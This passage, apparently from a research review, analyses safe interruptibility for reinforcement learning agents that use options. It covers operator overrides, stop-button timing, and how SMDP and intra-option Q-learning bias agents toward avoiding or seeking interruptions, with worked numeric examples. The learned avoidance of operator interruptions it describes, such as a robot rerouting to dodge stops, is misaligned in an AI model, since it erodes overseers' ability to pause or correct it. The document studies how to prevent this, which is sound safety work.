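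A fixed sequence of moves raises a similar problem. If an operator overrides the second move of "up, up, right", the agent needs a rule for whether to count that move as done. If it counts the move, it will turn right one cell too early.

A counter is also necessary when the agent checks for interruptions only at intervals. Klissarov and colleagues describe agents that reconsider their option every k steps. With k = 1, the state and option are enough to predict what happens next. With a larger k, the agent also needs to know how many steps remain until the next check. The same applies to a stop button. If the robot reads the button at cells 0, 5 and 10, a press at cell 4 takes effect one step later, but a press at cell 6 takes effect four steps later. The delay can't be worked out from the cell alone, since the robot might have started elsewhere or paused on the way. When k equals the full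 length of the option, every interruption is deferred until the option ends.

Some agents carry a learned memory instead of an explicit counter. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* distinguishes drone controllers by how much they need to remember. A stabilising controller can recompute its commands from the aircraft's current state, so an interruption doesn't affect its later decisions. A navigation policy that works over minutes or hours needs to remember information about traffic and the mission. During an override, its memory keeps updating from observations that the supervisor's manoeuvres produce, and the policy resumes with the updated memory. The paper therefore lets the rule that determines the executed action depend on the whole history of the flight.

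A step override can also end an option by accident. If the crossing option ends in any doorway, as the hallway options do, then backing the robot up to the doorway at cell 0 ends the option, and the robot has nothing to resume when the operator returns control. A designer could suspend the termination condition during overrides, but the robot might then regain control outside the room, where the option's policy is undefined.

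### Writing the interruption policy as an option

Orseau and Armstrong's scheme has no explicit termination condition, but its independent draws imply one. An interruption in progress continues in the next state s′ with probability θI(s′). An option that reproduces it would therefore follow π_INT, could start wherever I is above 0, and would have the termination condition

β_INT(s′) = 1 − θI(s′)

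While the operator holds the button and θ is 0.9, this option ends with probability 0.1 at each step. As θ approaches 1, it lasts until the operator lets go.

A designer could instead give the interruption a fixed length, such as "stand still for three steps". Under the original scheme, the robot stays still for three steps in a row with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. With the three-step option, one draw covers all three steps, so the probability is 0.9, but the operator can no longer release the robot after one step.

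In either version, the option framework leaves out that the agent did not choose the interruption. If "stand still for three steps" were also one of the agent's ordinary options, a record of the options it ran would not show whether the agent or the operator had chosen that option.

Langlois and Everitt keep this distinction by giving the agent two policies. The virtual policy is the one the agent has learned, and the empirical policy describes what it does once others have modified its actions. For an agent with options, the two policies can differ in the choice of action or the choice of option. A step override makes the agent take a different action from the one its option prescribes, while deferred interruptions and terminating overrides make it follow a different option from the one it would otherwise have followed.

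### What each form offers an overseer

The three forms differ in the delay before a response and in how serious a failed draw is, which happens when the interruption ceiling lets the agent ignore the request.

| Form | First chance to respond | Cost of a failed draw | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred interruption | At the far door, six steps later | Another whole option | Tasks that are dangerous to leave half done |
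| Step override | At cell 4 | One more step towards the person | A brief obstruction |
| Terminating override | At cell 4 | One more step towards the person | A task that is no longer the right one |

A deferred interruption lets the agent reach a planned endpoint, so a robot carrying a tray, for example, can put it down before stopping. A terminating override can leave an agent in a place where none of its options can start. In one navigation task, Sutton and colleagues gave an agent seven options, each leading to a landmark and available only within a certain distance of it. An operator who moved that agent out of range of all seven landmarks would leave it with no option to choose. Letting the agent also choose single actions, or giving it a fallback option that can start anywhere, would solve this.

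A scientific consensus from an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing AI agents. It requires that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Deferred interruptions do not meet this principle, because the robot takes six more steps whatever the operator does. A step override lets the operator pause the robot, and a terminating override lets the operator stop or redirect it. Neither undoes what the robot has already done, unless the interruption policy includes a way to repair it. Both also fail on some requests while θ is below 1.

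Some options allow only deferral. In their work on medical treatment, Fatemi and colleagues assume that nobody observes the patient between visits, so a physician cannot interrupt a prescription partway. A vehicle's momentum can also delay an interruption, though for less time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) includes a driving task in which, at each step, the vehicle repeats its previous move with probability 0.3 whatever the agent selects. If the robot in the room had the same inertia and was ordered to stop immediately, it would still hit the person 30 per cent of the time if they were one cell ahead, and 9 per cent of the time if they were two cells ahead.

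An overseer who cannot stop an option can still influence whether it starts. Ascari and colleagues estimate the probability that an entire option will run safely by multiplying the safety probabilities of its steps and averaging over the ways it might unfold. If crossing a room takes ten steps, each safe with probability 0.99, the crossing is safe with probability about 0.90. The agent learns these estimates from experience, one step at a time, without a model of its environment. A "shield" then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the agent would cross the room half the time and wait half the time. If crossing is safe with probability 0.5 and waiting is always safe, the shielded agent crosses only a third of the time.

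Ascari and colleagues tested the shield on simulated streets, where each option drove the agent to the next intersection and pedestrians blocked the shortest route in about half the episodes. On the larger of two maps, agents with safety estimates learned in advance committed almost no violations. Agents that learned the estimates during training committed 87 per cent fewer than unshielded agents with the same options. These tests assumed correct safety rules and error-free sensors.

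The shield only compares options with one another, so if crossing and waiting were equally dangerous, the agent would choose between them as before. The shield also acts only when the agent chooses an option, so it can account for the general risk that someone will walk into the robot's path but cannot respond when the person with the ladder appears. If the robot's state included that person, the same method could estimate the safety of the remaining six steps, but an overseer would need a step override or a terminating override to act on the estimate.

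## Does the guarantee survive when the agent learns about whole options?

The guarantee survives if interruptions take effect only at option boundaries, because each option then functions as a single action. It generally fails if interruptions occur while an option is running, because SMDP Q-learning makes one update per option and credits the option with everything that happened between its start and its end, including whatever an operator did.

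No published theorem appears to state either result. Orseau and Armstrong proved their results for agents that can change course at every step. The section on interruptions in the survey by Klissarov and colleagues concerns agents that drop their own options. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, from October 2026, reviews six areas of research related to overriding a learned policy, but options are not among them. The arguments and calculations below are therefore unpublished derivations, except where a source is named. They combine the theorem that an MDP with options is an SMDP with the single-step results on safe interruptibility.

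### Interruptions at option boundaries

Suppose that every interruption is deferred, so nobody interferes with an option once it has started.

The SMDP Q-learning update for an option o that started in state s uses the reward r, the duration k, the end state s′ and the agent's current estimates. Given s and o, the probabilities of r, k and s′ depend only on the environment and the option itself, so the interruption ceiling θ does not affect them. It also does not affect the maximum over the next options, which is the same whichever option the operator imposes. The update therefore passes the test that El Mhamdi and colleagues set for single actions.

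Q-learning over whole options converges as it does over single actions. Every option lasts at least one step, so γᵏ is at most γ, and errors in the estimates shrink at least as fast as in ordinary Q-learning. Sutton and colleagues give the convergence result for SMDP Q-learning without interruptions, which requires only that the agent keep trying every option in every state where it makes decisions. The square-root schedule for single actions ensures this if n(s) counts the decisions made in state s. The length of the options makes no difference, because an option that has started always finishes.

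The agent must also be able to get from any decision state to any other using its options. An agent with only hallway options makes nearly all its decisions in the hallways, so it needs no estimates for most cells inside the rooms.

The agent converges to the best policy over the options it has. If those options include every single-step action, that policy is as good as the best policy of any kind, and the guarantee is as strong as the original.

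If the agent would have started one option and the operator imposes another, the agent must also credit the result to the option that ran. The operator might instead impose a behaviour that the agent cannot choose for itself, such as standing still for three steps. The agent can then skip the update, but it must leave that behaviour out of the maximum, or its estimates will be based on a choice it does not have. The operator decides to interrupt before the imposed behaviour begins, so the decision cannot depend on the outcome, and skipping the update causes no bias here.

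The warfarin problem studied by Fatemi and colleagues fits this pattern. A physician who overrules the recommended dose at a clinic visit changes which prescription the patient follows until the next visit, but not the effects of any given prescription.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) deliberately uses boundary overrides in training a robot arm. The arm's scheduler chooses among three options: letting the learned policy act, steering the arm back to a demonstrated path, or running a program written for the task. If the scheduler came to choose mostly the last two, it might never be updated to reflect improvements in the learned policy. The system therefore overrides the scheduler from time to time, running the learned policy at each option boundary for a while, and stores the results as ordinary experience of that option.

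These overrides come from the system itself, but they have the same form as an operator's deferred interruptions. The convergence theorem does not cover the system as a whole, because it requires a fixed set of options and the learned policy keeps changing.

### Interruptions inside an option

If the operator can take over at any step, an option's reward, duration and end state depend on θ even when the starting state and the option are fixed, so the update fails the test.

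This is consistent with Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning ignores any modification of the agent's actions. Their proof relies on the Bellman optimality equation, which contains the environment's transition probabilities and rewards but not the rule that modifies the actions. The equation for options also contains transition probabilities, but these depend partly on the option's own policy and termination condition. An override inside the option changes these probabilities, so the equation depends on the modification rule. When Q-learning chooses among options, it ignores changes to its choice of option but treats everything that happens inside an option as part of the environment.

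In effect, the operator has replaced the option with a different one. If θ is constant, "go to the far door, with interruptions" is also a well-defined option, and SMDP Q-learning converges to the best values for the altered set of options. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, given that the interruptions will continue. Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example showed that such a policy is not safely interruptible.

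Better record-keeping was enough for Rainbow in the off-switch grid, but it cannot solve this problem for whole options. The agent can record an overridden step under the action it carried out, whereas its behavior during an interrupted option often matches no option in its table. For example, a robot that walks four cells, stands still for three steps and then walks on has not run any of its listed options.

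An interruption can cause the bias even if it only delays the agent. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the far door, the crossing takes ten steps and γ = 0.9. The crossing is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. If an operator holds the robot still for three steps on every crossing, the option ends after thirteen steps and its estimated value falls to 0.9¹², or about 0.282. An uninterrupted twelve-step detour is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.314. The robot therefore learns to take the detour, although the direct crossing would be better if the interruptions stopped.

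### Four ways to record an interrupted option

A small example without discounting shows how the bias depends on the way the agent records an interrupted run. An option called Carry leads to state G or state B with equal probability. Continuing with Carry earns 1 from G and 0.4 from B. Another option, Return, would earn 0.8 from B, but under call-and-return execution an agent running Carry can't switch to it. Carry's true value is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

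Interruptions strike only at B, with probability δ, and end the episode with a reward of 0. If the operator presses the button every time the agent reaches B, then δ equals the interruption ceiling and approaches 1 as the ceiling rises. The designer has four obvious choices for an interrupted run:

- charge the option with the interrupted outcome, a reward of 0;
- cut the run at B and add the value of the best option there, 0.8;
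- discard the run and make no update;
- cut the run at B and add the value of continuing with Carry, 0.4.

Suppose that the agent already has correct values for both options at B. Under the charging rule, its estimate for Carry converges to

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × [(1 − δ) × 0.4 + δ × 0] = 0.7 − 0.2δ

Replacing the final 0 with 0.8 gives 0.7 + 0.2δ, and replacing it with 0.4 gives 0.7. An agent that discards interrupted runs collects the same total reward as one that counts them as 0, but divides it by fewer runs. It discards a fraction δ/2 of all runs, so its estimate is (0.7 − 0.2δ) / (1 − 0.5δ).

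The last two columns show which option the agent prefers, at δ = 1/2 and in the limit, when its only alternative has a known value of 0.65 or 0.75.

| Treatment of an interrupted run | Estimate at δ = 1/2 | Estimate as δ → 1 | Choice against 0.65 | Choice against 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the interrupted outcome | 0.6 | 0.5 | Rival (wrong) | Rival |
| Cut, add the best option's value | 0.8 | 0.9 | Carry | Carry (wrong) |
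| Discard the run | 0.8 | 1.0 | Carry | Carry (wrong) |
| Cut, add Carry's own value | 0.7 | 0.7 | Carry | Rival |

Against a rival option worth 0.65, the agent should choose Carry. An agent that counts interrupted runs against Carry stops choosing it once δ exceeds 1/4, because it has learned to avoid the place where interruptions happen. Against a rival worth 0.75, the agent should choose the rival. An agent that adds the best option's value switches to Carry once δ exceeds 1/4, and an agent that discards interrupted runs switches once δ exceeds 2/7. Both have learned to seek out interruptions, in the sense that they choose an option that exposes them to the operator over a better one that doesn't.

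An evaluation that tests only for avoidance, as the off-switch grid does, could miss the second kind of error, because agents that seek interruptions would get the comparison with 0.65 right.

Safe interruptibility requires the ceiling θ to approach 1, which moves the three biased estimates further from 0.7. An agent that wrongly rejects Carry for an alternative worth 0.65, or chooses it over one worth 0.75, loses 0.05 per episode relative to the best uninterrupted choice. This loss does not shrink over time, so the agent fails even the weak version of the definition.

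The agent that counts interrupted runs against the option estimates its own reward correctly, since Carry yields 0.6 on average at δ = 1/2, but it wrongly optimises the interrupted task. The other two biased agents get both the reward and the objective wrong. They expect 0.8 from Carry and receive 0.6, when the rival would have yielded 0.75. They gain nothing from the interruptions they seek, and their preference comes entirely from how they record their experience.

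### Charging an option and the time-limit error

Counting an interruption against an option's value resembles an error in ordinary reinforcement learning. Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and restart the agent elsewhere to give it more varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a common mistake to treat such a cut-off as a true ending, which assumes that no reward would have followed. It corrects this by adding the discounted value of the last state whenever something other than the task ends the episode.

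They demonstrated the difference in a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner, where each move subtracted 1 from the total reward and episodes ended after three steps. A Q-learning agent that treated the cut-offs as real endings always headed for the nearer goal. With the correction, it learned to head for the more rewarding one. In a simulation of a hopping robot, an agent trained with the correction on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

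The effect can also be large in practical training. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the correction raised the total reward of walking robots by about 10 to 20 per cent on flat and rough ground. Robots could learn to walk without it, so this kind of error may not cause an obvious failure.

Many agents store past steps in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly, which makes the error worse. Pardo and colleagues argue that how often an agent reaches a time limit depends on its current behaviour, so stored cut-offs become misleading as that behaviour changes. If the agent counts interruptions against its options' values, there is a further problem because the ceiling θ rises during training. Runs of Carry recorded at θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.9 in effect describe two different options, and an agent that learns from both gets a mixture of their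 values.

Some early endings should not be corrected. If a task really lasts for a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues treat the limit as part of the environment and give the agent a clock. Some designers also want an agent to learn from interruptions. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier method, RLIF, that turns the start of a human intervention into a negative reward. This makes sense if people step in only when the agent has made a mistake, but it teaches the agent, by design, to avoid interruptions.

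### Cutting an option short

Pardo and colleagues write that their correction is valid for any cause of early termination. It works for options, provided the agent adds the right value. Their formula adds the value of continuing with the same policy from the last state. For an agent running Carry, that value is the 0.4 it would earn by continuing from B.

SMDP Q-learning makes it easy to add the wrong one. Its ordinary update adds the value of the best next option, so a programmer who treats an interruption as an early option boundary will add 0.8. This would be correct in single-step Q-learning, because the agent makes a new choice at every step. With options, the update gives Carry credit for a chance to switch to Return, which an agent running Carry does not get unless someone interrupts it. In this example, even an interrupted agent does not get that chance, because the interruption ends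 the episode.

The limit of 0.9 is the correct value of a different option, which follows Carry to B and always ends there. When δ is between 0 and 1, the estimate is a weighted average of the values of this shorter option and the full one. The agent therefore learns the value of an option whose length depends partly on the operator, but then runs the full option that the designer wrote.

Lin and colleagues' robot system updates its scheduler this way. An external safety override ends whichever option is running, and the update then adds the discounted value of the best available option, unless the episode is over. The bias is probably small here. Human intervention was rare (0.77 per cent averaged over five tasks), and in the Carry example the error is only 0.2δ. The option that runs the learned policy also has a limited duration, so an override brings forward a choice the scheduler would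 soon have made. The same update could do more harm in a system with long options and an operator who often intervenes at the same point.

Adding the value of continuing avoids the bias, but the agent needs to know that value. An SMDP update for a run of Carry changes only the estimate for the state where the run began, so the agent learns nothing about Carry at B from a run that began elsewhere. To learn the value of 0.4, the agent must sometimes start Carry at B and finish it, or use a method that learns from the steps inside an option.

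### Discarding interrupted runs

Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that deleting interrupted experience to keep an agent from learning about interruptions is likely to introduce a bias. They cite a short online post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, in which an agent chooses between two actions worth γ/2 and γ/3. The action worth γ/3 sometimes leads to a bad state, where an operator always interrupts. Once the agent deletes every interrupted episode, the bad state disappears from its records and its estimate for that action doubles to 2γ/3. The agent then prefers that action, so it is interrupted more often.

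The estimate for Carry is wrong for the same reason. Deleting interrupted runs removes some visits to B but no visits to G, so Carry appears to reach G more often than it does. As δ approaches 1, nearly all surviving runs pass through G and the estimate approaches 1.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that agents can safely discard interrupted single steps, because the operator decides whether to interrupt before the outcome occurs. With a whole option, the operator decides after part of the outcome has occurred. The agent has already reached B by then, so the uninterrupted runs are a biased sample.

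Discarding interrupted runs can bias the agent's estimates even when the operator treats every state alike. Suppose a hallway option lasts three steps half the time and five steps the other half, and an interruption takes effect at each step with probability 0.5. A three-step run finishes with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and a five-step run with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031, so 80 per cent of the completed runs are short ones. With γ = 0.9, the agent estimates the average discount on whatever follows the option at about 0.701, but the true value is about 0.660. As the ceiling on the interruption probability approaches 1, almost all completed runs are short, and the estimate rises towards 0.729, the value for an option that always takes three steps.

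Discarding avoids this bias if every possible course of an option has the same chance of finishing without an interruption. This is true, for example, of an option with a fixed number of steps and the same probability of interruption at each step. Few useful options meet this condition, because most respond to what happens along the way.

### When the agent can also choose single actions

The agent in the Carry example cannot do the same job one step at a time. Many agents can, and for them charging does less harm than in the example.

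No behaviour is worth more than the optimal one, so an interruption that only changes the agent's behaviour cannot make an option worth more than the optimal value of the state where it starts. Attributing the outcome of an interrupted run to the option can therefore lower the option's estimate but cannot raise it above that optimal value. The estimates for single actions remain correct, because a single action is an option that lasts one step and interruptions happen only between steps. This means the highest estimate in every state is the true optimal value, and an agent that always chooses an option with the highest estimate acts optimally for the uninterrupted task.

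Where operators tend to interrupt an option and so reduce its reward, the option's estimated value falls, and the agent stops using it and takes the same route in single moves. The agent no longer avoids the operator, but it loses much of the speed that options provide in planning and exploration.

Single actions are a less reliable fix for the other biased rules. Suppose single actions could reproduce every part of Carry and Return. The agent could then go as far as B one step at a time and switch to Return there, for a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. An agent that discards interrupted runs would still prefer Carry in the limit, because it rates Carry at 1.0. An agent that cuts runs and adds the best option's value would rate Carry at 0.7 + 0.2δ. That is below 0.9, but the gap closes as δ approaches 1, and small errors in the estimates could then lead the agent to run Carry to its end,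 for a true value of 0.7.

### Why long options rarely finish

Interruptions inside an option also limit how often the agent can complete it. If the operator holds the button down throughout an option with d interruptible steps, and the interruption ceiling is θ at every step, the agent completes the option uninterrupted with probability (1 − θ)ᵈ. The same factor limited exploration by Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues found a similar factor for groups, where m agents are all free to explore at the same moment with probability (1 − θ)ᵐ.

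Suppose that the agent follows the square-root schedule and has visited all the states along an option's path about equally often. On the nth visit to the starting state, the probability that the agent picks this particular one of m options as an experiment and then completes it is about

(c / (m√n)) × (c′/√n)ᵈ = c c′ᵈ / (m n^((d+1)/2))

For d = 1 this is proportional to 1/n, whose sum is infinite, so the single-step guarantee holds. For d = 2 it is proportional to 1/n^1.5, whose sum is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent completes the exploratory option only finitely often. With c = c′ = 1 and two options, the agent is expected to complete a two-step exploratory option about 1.3 times over its whole lifetime.

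This limit applies even to the option that the agent currently prefers. The agent picks it almost every time, so only the survival factor matters, which shrinks like 1/n^(d/2). If the preferred option has three or more interruptible steps, the sum is again finite and the agent eventually stops completing it. An agent that discards interrupted runs would then be unable to improve on what it had learned early on.

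The assumption about visit counts matters. If the agent enters a corridor only through one rarely chosen option, the counts there stay low. This keeps the ceilings low too, so some runs continue to get through indefinitely. The problem arises on paths that many options share, where frequent visits have already raised the ceilings.

The logarithmic schedule avoids the problem in principle. The chance of choosing and completing an option then shrinks only like 1/(log t)^(d+1), where t is the elapsed time, and these chances sum to infinity for every fixed d. If the agent can reach every decision state from every other through options of limited length, it completes each option infinitely often.

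In practice, however, the agent may have to wait far too long to finish an option. After a million steps with c′ = 1, the chance of finishing an option under constant requests is about 1 in 190 for a two-step option, 2 in a million for a five-step option and 4 in a trillion for a ten-step option. These figures assume the agent has already picked the option, so the overall chance is lower.

A designer could keep visit-based schedules but make the ceiling rise more slowly. With exploration still at c/√n, a ceiling of 1 − c′/n^(1/(2d)) makes the chance of a completed experiment proportional to 1/n again, for any d. For a ten-step option with c′ = 1, the ceiling is only 0.37 after 10,000 visits, compared with 0.99 under the single-step schedule, and it takes 10²⁰ visits to reach 0.9. Choosing c′ = 0.1 raises the ceiling after 10,000 visits to about 0.94, but multiplies the chance of completing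 the option by 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

More exploration has a limited benefit. If the exploration probability barely decreased, 1 − θ could shrink almost as fast as 1/n^(1/d). For the ten-step option, θ could then be at most about 0.60 after 10,000 visits.

All these figures assume that an operator requests an interruption at every step. If there is a fixed chance, however small, that nobody presses the button during a given run, the agent keeps completing its options under either of the original schedules. A supervisor can therefore help exploration more by choosing some runs to leave alone before they start than by any adjustment to the ceiling. These runs also give the agent an unbiased sample of what the option does, as long as it can tell them apart from runs that merely happened not to be interrupted.

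## Which learning rules are unaffected by interruptions inside an option?

Intra-option Q-learning can still learn the correct values when an operator interrupts options partway, provided that each option's own actions are sometimes carried out. Unlike SMDP Q-learning, it updates after every step, so it can learn from the steps whose actions an option would have chosen and ignore the rest.

### How intra-option Q-learning works

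Sutton and colleagues begin with the value of arriving in a state while an option is running. When the agent arrives in s′, option o continues with probability 1 − β(s′). Otherwise it ends, and the agent picks the best option available there. The value on arrival is therefore

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max Q(s′, o′)

Here β is the termination condition of option o, and the maximum runs over the options o′ that the agent may start in s′. After each step, the agent moves its old estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value on arrival:

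Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ U(s′, o) − Q(s, o) ]

Suppose that the robot crossing the room moves from cell 4 to cell 5 and receives no reward, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Its value estimates for "go to the far door" are 0.4 in cell 4 and 0.6 in cell 5, where its best option has an estimated value of 0.7. The option never ends inside the room, so the target is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the estimate for cell 4 rises from 0.4 to 0.47. If the option instead ended in cell 5 with probability 0.2, the value on arrival would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62. The target would then be 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.558, and the new estimate would be 0.479.

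The agent applies this update to every option that would have chosen the action just taken, whichever option was running. A step to the right from cell 4 updates "go to the far door", the single action "right" and any other option that moves right in that cell.

An agent can therefore evaluate options that it never runs. Sutton and colleagues had an agent move at random through the four rooms, and its estimates for the hallway options approached the correct values even though it never selected one. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) reports a similar result in a version of the task that never ends. The agent again moved at random, for up to 200,000 steps. When tested, the policy based on its learned option values reached the goal once every 14 steps, the best possible rate.

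These experiments resemble an extreme case of outside interruption, in which somebody else picks every move. A random move matches a given hallway option's choice about a quarter of the time, and the agents learned from these isolated matches, even though the chance of ten in a row is about one in a million.

### The convergence theorem

Sutton and colleagues proved that intra-option Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the best values the set of options allows. The theorem covers Markov options with deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. It holds whatever options the agent runs while learning, provided that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes meet the usual conditions.

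The main step of the proof shows that each update shrinks errors on average. If no estimate is wrong by more than e, then Q(s′, o) is wrong by at most e, and so is the maximum over the next options. The value on arrival is a weighted average of the two, so it is also wrong by at most e, and discounting reduces the error in the target to at most γe. This argument doesn't depend on how the agent reached state s or why it took the action.

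Without interruptions, intra-option Q-learning and SMDP Q-learning have the same target values. Wan, Yu and Sutton proved this for agents that maximise average reward per step in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The equation for whole options and the equation for single steps have the same solutions, as long as the options are Markov and each has some chance of ending within a limited time.

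### What the theorem implies for interruptions

The theorem does not deal with outside interruptions. The guarantee below comes from an unpublished derivation that combines the theorem with Orseau and Armstrong's single-step results.

An interruption changes which transitions the agent experiences, but not the results of any single action. Once the state and the executed action are fixed, the intra-option update depends only on the environment, the options' definitions and the current estimates. None of these contains the interruption ceiling θ, so the update meets El Mhamdi and colleagues' condition for single actions. The estimates therefore converge to the same values as without interruptions, and the agent's base policy becomes the best available over its options.

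The following conditions are sufficient:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, γ is below 1, and the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and option.
- The options are fixed, Markov and deterministic, and each one eventually ends if left alone.
- The agent knows each option's policy and termination condition, since the update uses both.
- The agent records the action it carried out, not the one it intended, and uses the option's own β even if the operator ended the option early.
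- In every state where an option may be running, the agent carries out that option's own action infinitely often.
- The step sizes shrink as in ordinary Q-learning, and exploration among options fades.

If the options include every single-step action, the result is as strong as the original guarantee. Otherwise, the agent is safely interruptible only relative to the best policy over its options. The comparison between the two futures should also begin at an option boundary, or with the same option running in both, because an agent partway through a poor option is still committed to it.

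In the earlier example, an operator held the robot still for three steps on every crossing. SMDP Q-learning lowered the crossing's value from 0.387 to 0.282, so the robot switched to a detour. Intra-option Q-learning does not use the three held steps to update the crossing's value, because the crossing option would not have chosen to stand still. The value stays at 0.387, and the robot keeps using the direct route. In the Carry example, the same rule gives the correct value of 0.7, provided Carry sometimes continues from B.

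An agent that plans ahead can protect its predictions in the same way. Wan and colleagues' 2021 paper gives step-by-step updates for an option's total reward, end state and duration. The duration update counts one step plus, if the option continues, the estimated time remaining from the next state. An agent that applies this update only to the option's own actions will still predict that the crossing takes ten steps, even if every crossing it has made took thirteen.

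### Each option's own action must get through

As with single actions, the ceiling must stay below 1 during learning, because the agent learns nothing about an option in a state where the operator always overrides it. Suppose the robot never takes its own step from cell 4. Its estimate for "go to the far door" in that cell stays at the starting value the designer chose, and the error spreads back to the earlier cells. With a starting value of 0, the robot learns that crossing from cell 0 is worthless, so it would avoid the interruption. With a starting value of 1, it learns that crossing is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, well above the correct 0.387, so it would seek the interruption.

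However, an intra-option learner does not need complete uninterrupted runs, which are very rare for long options. It can update whenever a single step is not interrupted, which happens about one time in ten if the operator holds the button down and θ is 0.9. A step override leaves the option running, so if the operator only holds the robot still, the robot eventually takes every step of the crossing.

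Overrides that undo progress are harder to handle. If the operator carries the robot back to its starting door each time, the robot needs nine uninterrupted moves in a row to reach cell 9. Under the square-root schedule, which counts all visits to a cell, the robot might stop reaching the far end of a rarely used option.

A designer can avoid this by counting visits separately for each combination of state and running option, and setting

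θ(s, o) = 1 − c′ / √n(s, o)

where n(s, o) is the number of steps the agent has begun in state s with option o running. If the robot is in a cell under some option infinitely often, the chances of an uninterrupted step add up to infinity, so the option's own action gets through infinitely often. The robot therefore also reaches each possible next cell under that option infinitely often, and the same argument applies there. To start every option infinitely often, the agent can explore at a rate of c/√k at its kth decision in each state. It must also be able to reach every decision state from every other using its options.

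This schedule makes the agent less obedient during unfamiliar options. With c′ = 1, if a robot has visited a cell 10,000 times but only 25 times under a particular option, its ceiling in that cell while running that option is 0.8 instead of 0.99. One in five stop requests would fail there, when the operator may have the most reason to stop the robot.

### A safe version of Sarsa for options

Sutton and colleagues expected that Sarsa could also learn from the steps inside options, though they had not tried it. The obvious version would be unsafe because it would update after each step using the value of whichever option was followed next. When an override terminates the current option, the operator may choose that next option.

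Suppose the robot reaches cell 5 during a crossing, and continuing from there is worth 0.656. With probability 0.9, the operator replaces the crossing with "stand still for three steps", and the robot then resumes. The replacement is worth 0.729 × 0.656, or about 0.478. Even if both values are correct at first, the average value of the next option is 0.9 × 0.478 + 0.1 × 0.656, or about 0.496. The update moves the estimate for cell 4 from 0.590 towards 0.9 × 0.496, or about 0.446, and the robot begins to avoid the crossing.

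Safe-Sarsa suggests a remedy, again an unpublished derivation. The agent uses the update

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, o⁺) − Q(s, o) ]

where it draws o⁺ as if nobody had intervened. With probability 1 − β(s′), o⁺ is the current option. Otherwise, the agent draws it from its own policy over options. The operator's choice determines what the agent does next but does not enter the update.

As with intra-option Q-learning, the agent updates only options that would have chosen the executed action. As exploration fades, its policy over options almost always picks the highest-valued option, so the average target approaches the one in intra-option Q-learning. Under the same conditions as before, the two methods should converge to the same values. The agent could also average over its possible next options instead of sampling one, as Wan and colleagues did in 2021 to evaluate a fixed policy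 over options.

### Separating when options stop from when they are assumed to stop

One-step updates pass information back slowly, because a reward at the far door first affects cell 9, then cell 8, and so on. In *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy*, Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2017) developed a method that learns from many steps at once but does not depend on when the options really stopped. They distinguish the behaviour termination ζ, which is the probability that an option stops during learning, from the target termination β, which is the probability assumed in the values being learned.

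They wanted both the faster learning that long options allow and the better solutions that frequent termination can produce. Their algorithm, Q(β), lets a designer run long options while learning the values of shorter ones. At each step of a run, it calculates an error:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ U(sₜ₊₁, o) − Q(sₜ, o)

The value on arrival U uses the target β. Here its second part averages over the policy over options μ, which gives the same result as the maximum when μ always picks the best option. The algorithm then updates the starting state using all the errors in the run:

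Q(s₀, o) ← Q(s₀, o) + α [ δ₀ + γ c₁ δ₁ + γ² c₁ c₂ δ₂ + … ]

The weights are called trace coefficients, and each is

cᵢ = (1 − ζ(sᵢ)) (1 − β(sᵢ) + β(sᵢ) μ(o | sᵢ))

The agent does not need to calculate the first factor, because it continues the sum while the option runs and stops when the option ends. The second factor reduces the weight of later steps if the target assumes that the agent might already have switched to something else. For example, if β is 0.5 and μ would pick the same option again half the time, this factor is 0.75.

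Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that, for a fixed μ, the average update has exactly one fixed point, meaning one set of values that it leaves unchanged. These are the correct values for options that stop according to β, and ζ does not affect them. It affects only the speed of learning. Each average update multiplies the largest possible error by at most

η = 1 − (1 − γ) E[ 1 + γ c₁ + γ² c₁ c₂ + … ]

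where E is an average over runs of the option. This factor is never greater than γ. They also proved convergence to the best values when μ always picks the option with the highest current estimate, provided that the initial estimates are low enough.

### Testing Q(β)

Harutyunyan and colleagues first tested Q(β) on a chain of 19 states. The agent started in the middle and chose at random between two options, one leading to the left end and one to the right. Q(β) had to estimate the values for a given target termination probability. They tried every pairing of behaviour and target termination probabilities from 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Q(β) learned the correct values, apart from a small error due to exploration, and learned faster when the options ran longer. The ordinary intra-option update used for comparison, which assumed the behaviour termination probability, got worse as the options ran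 longer.

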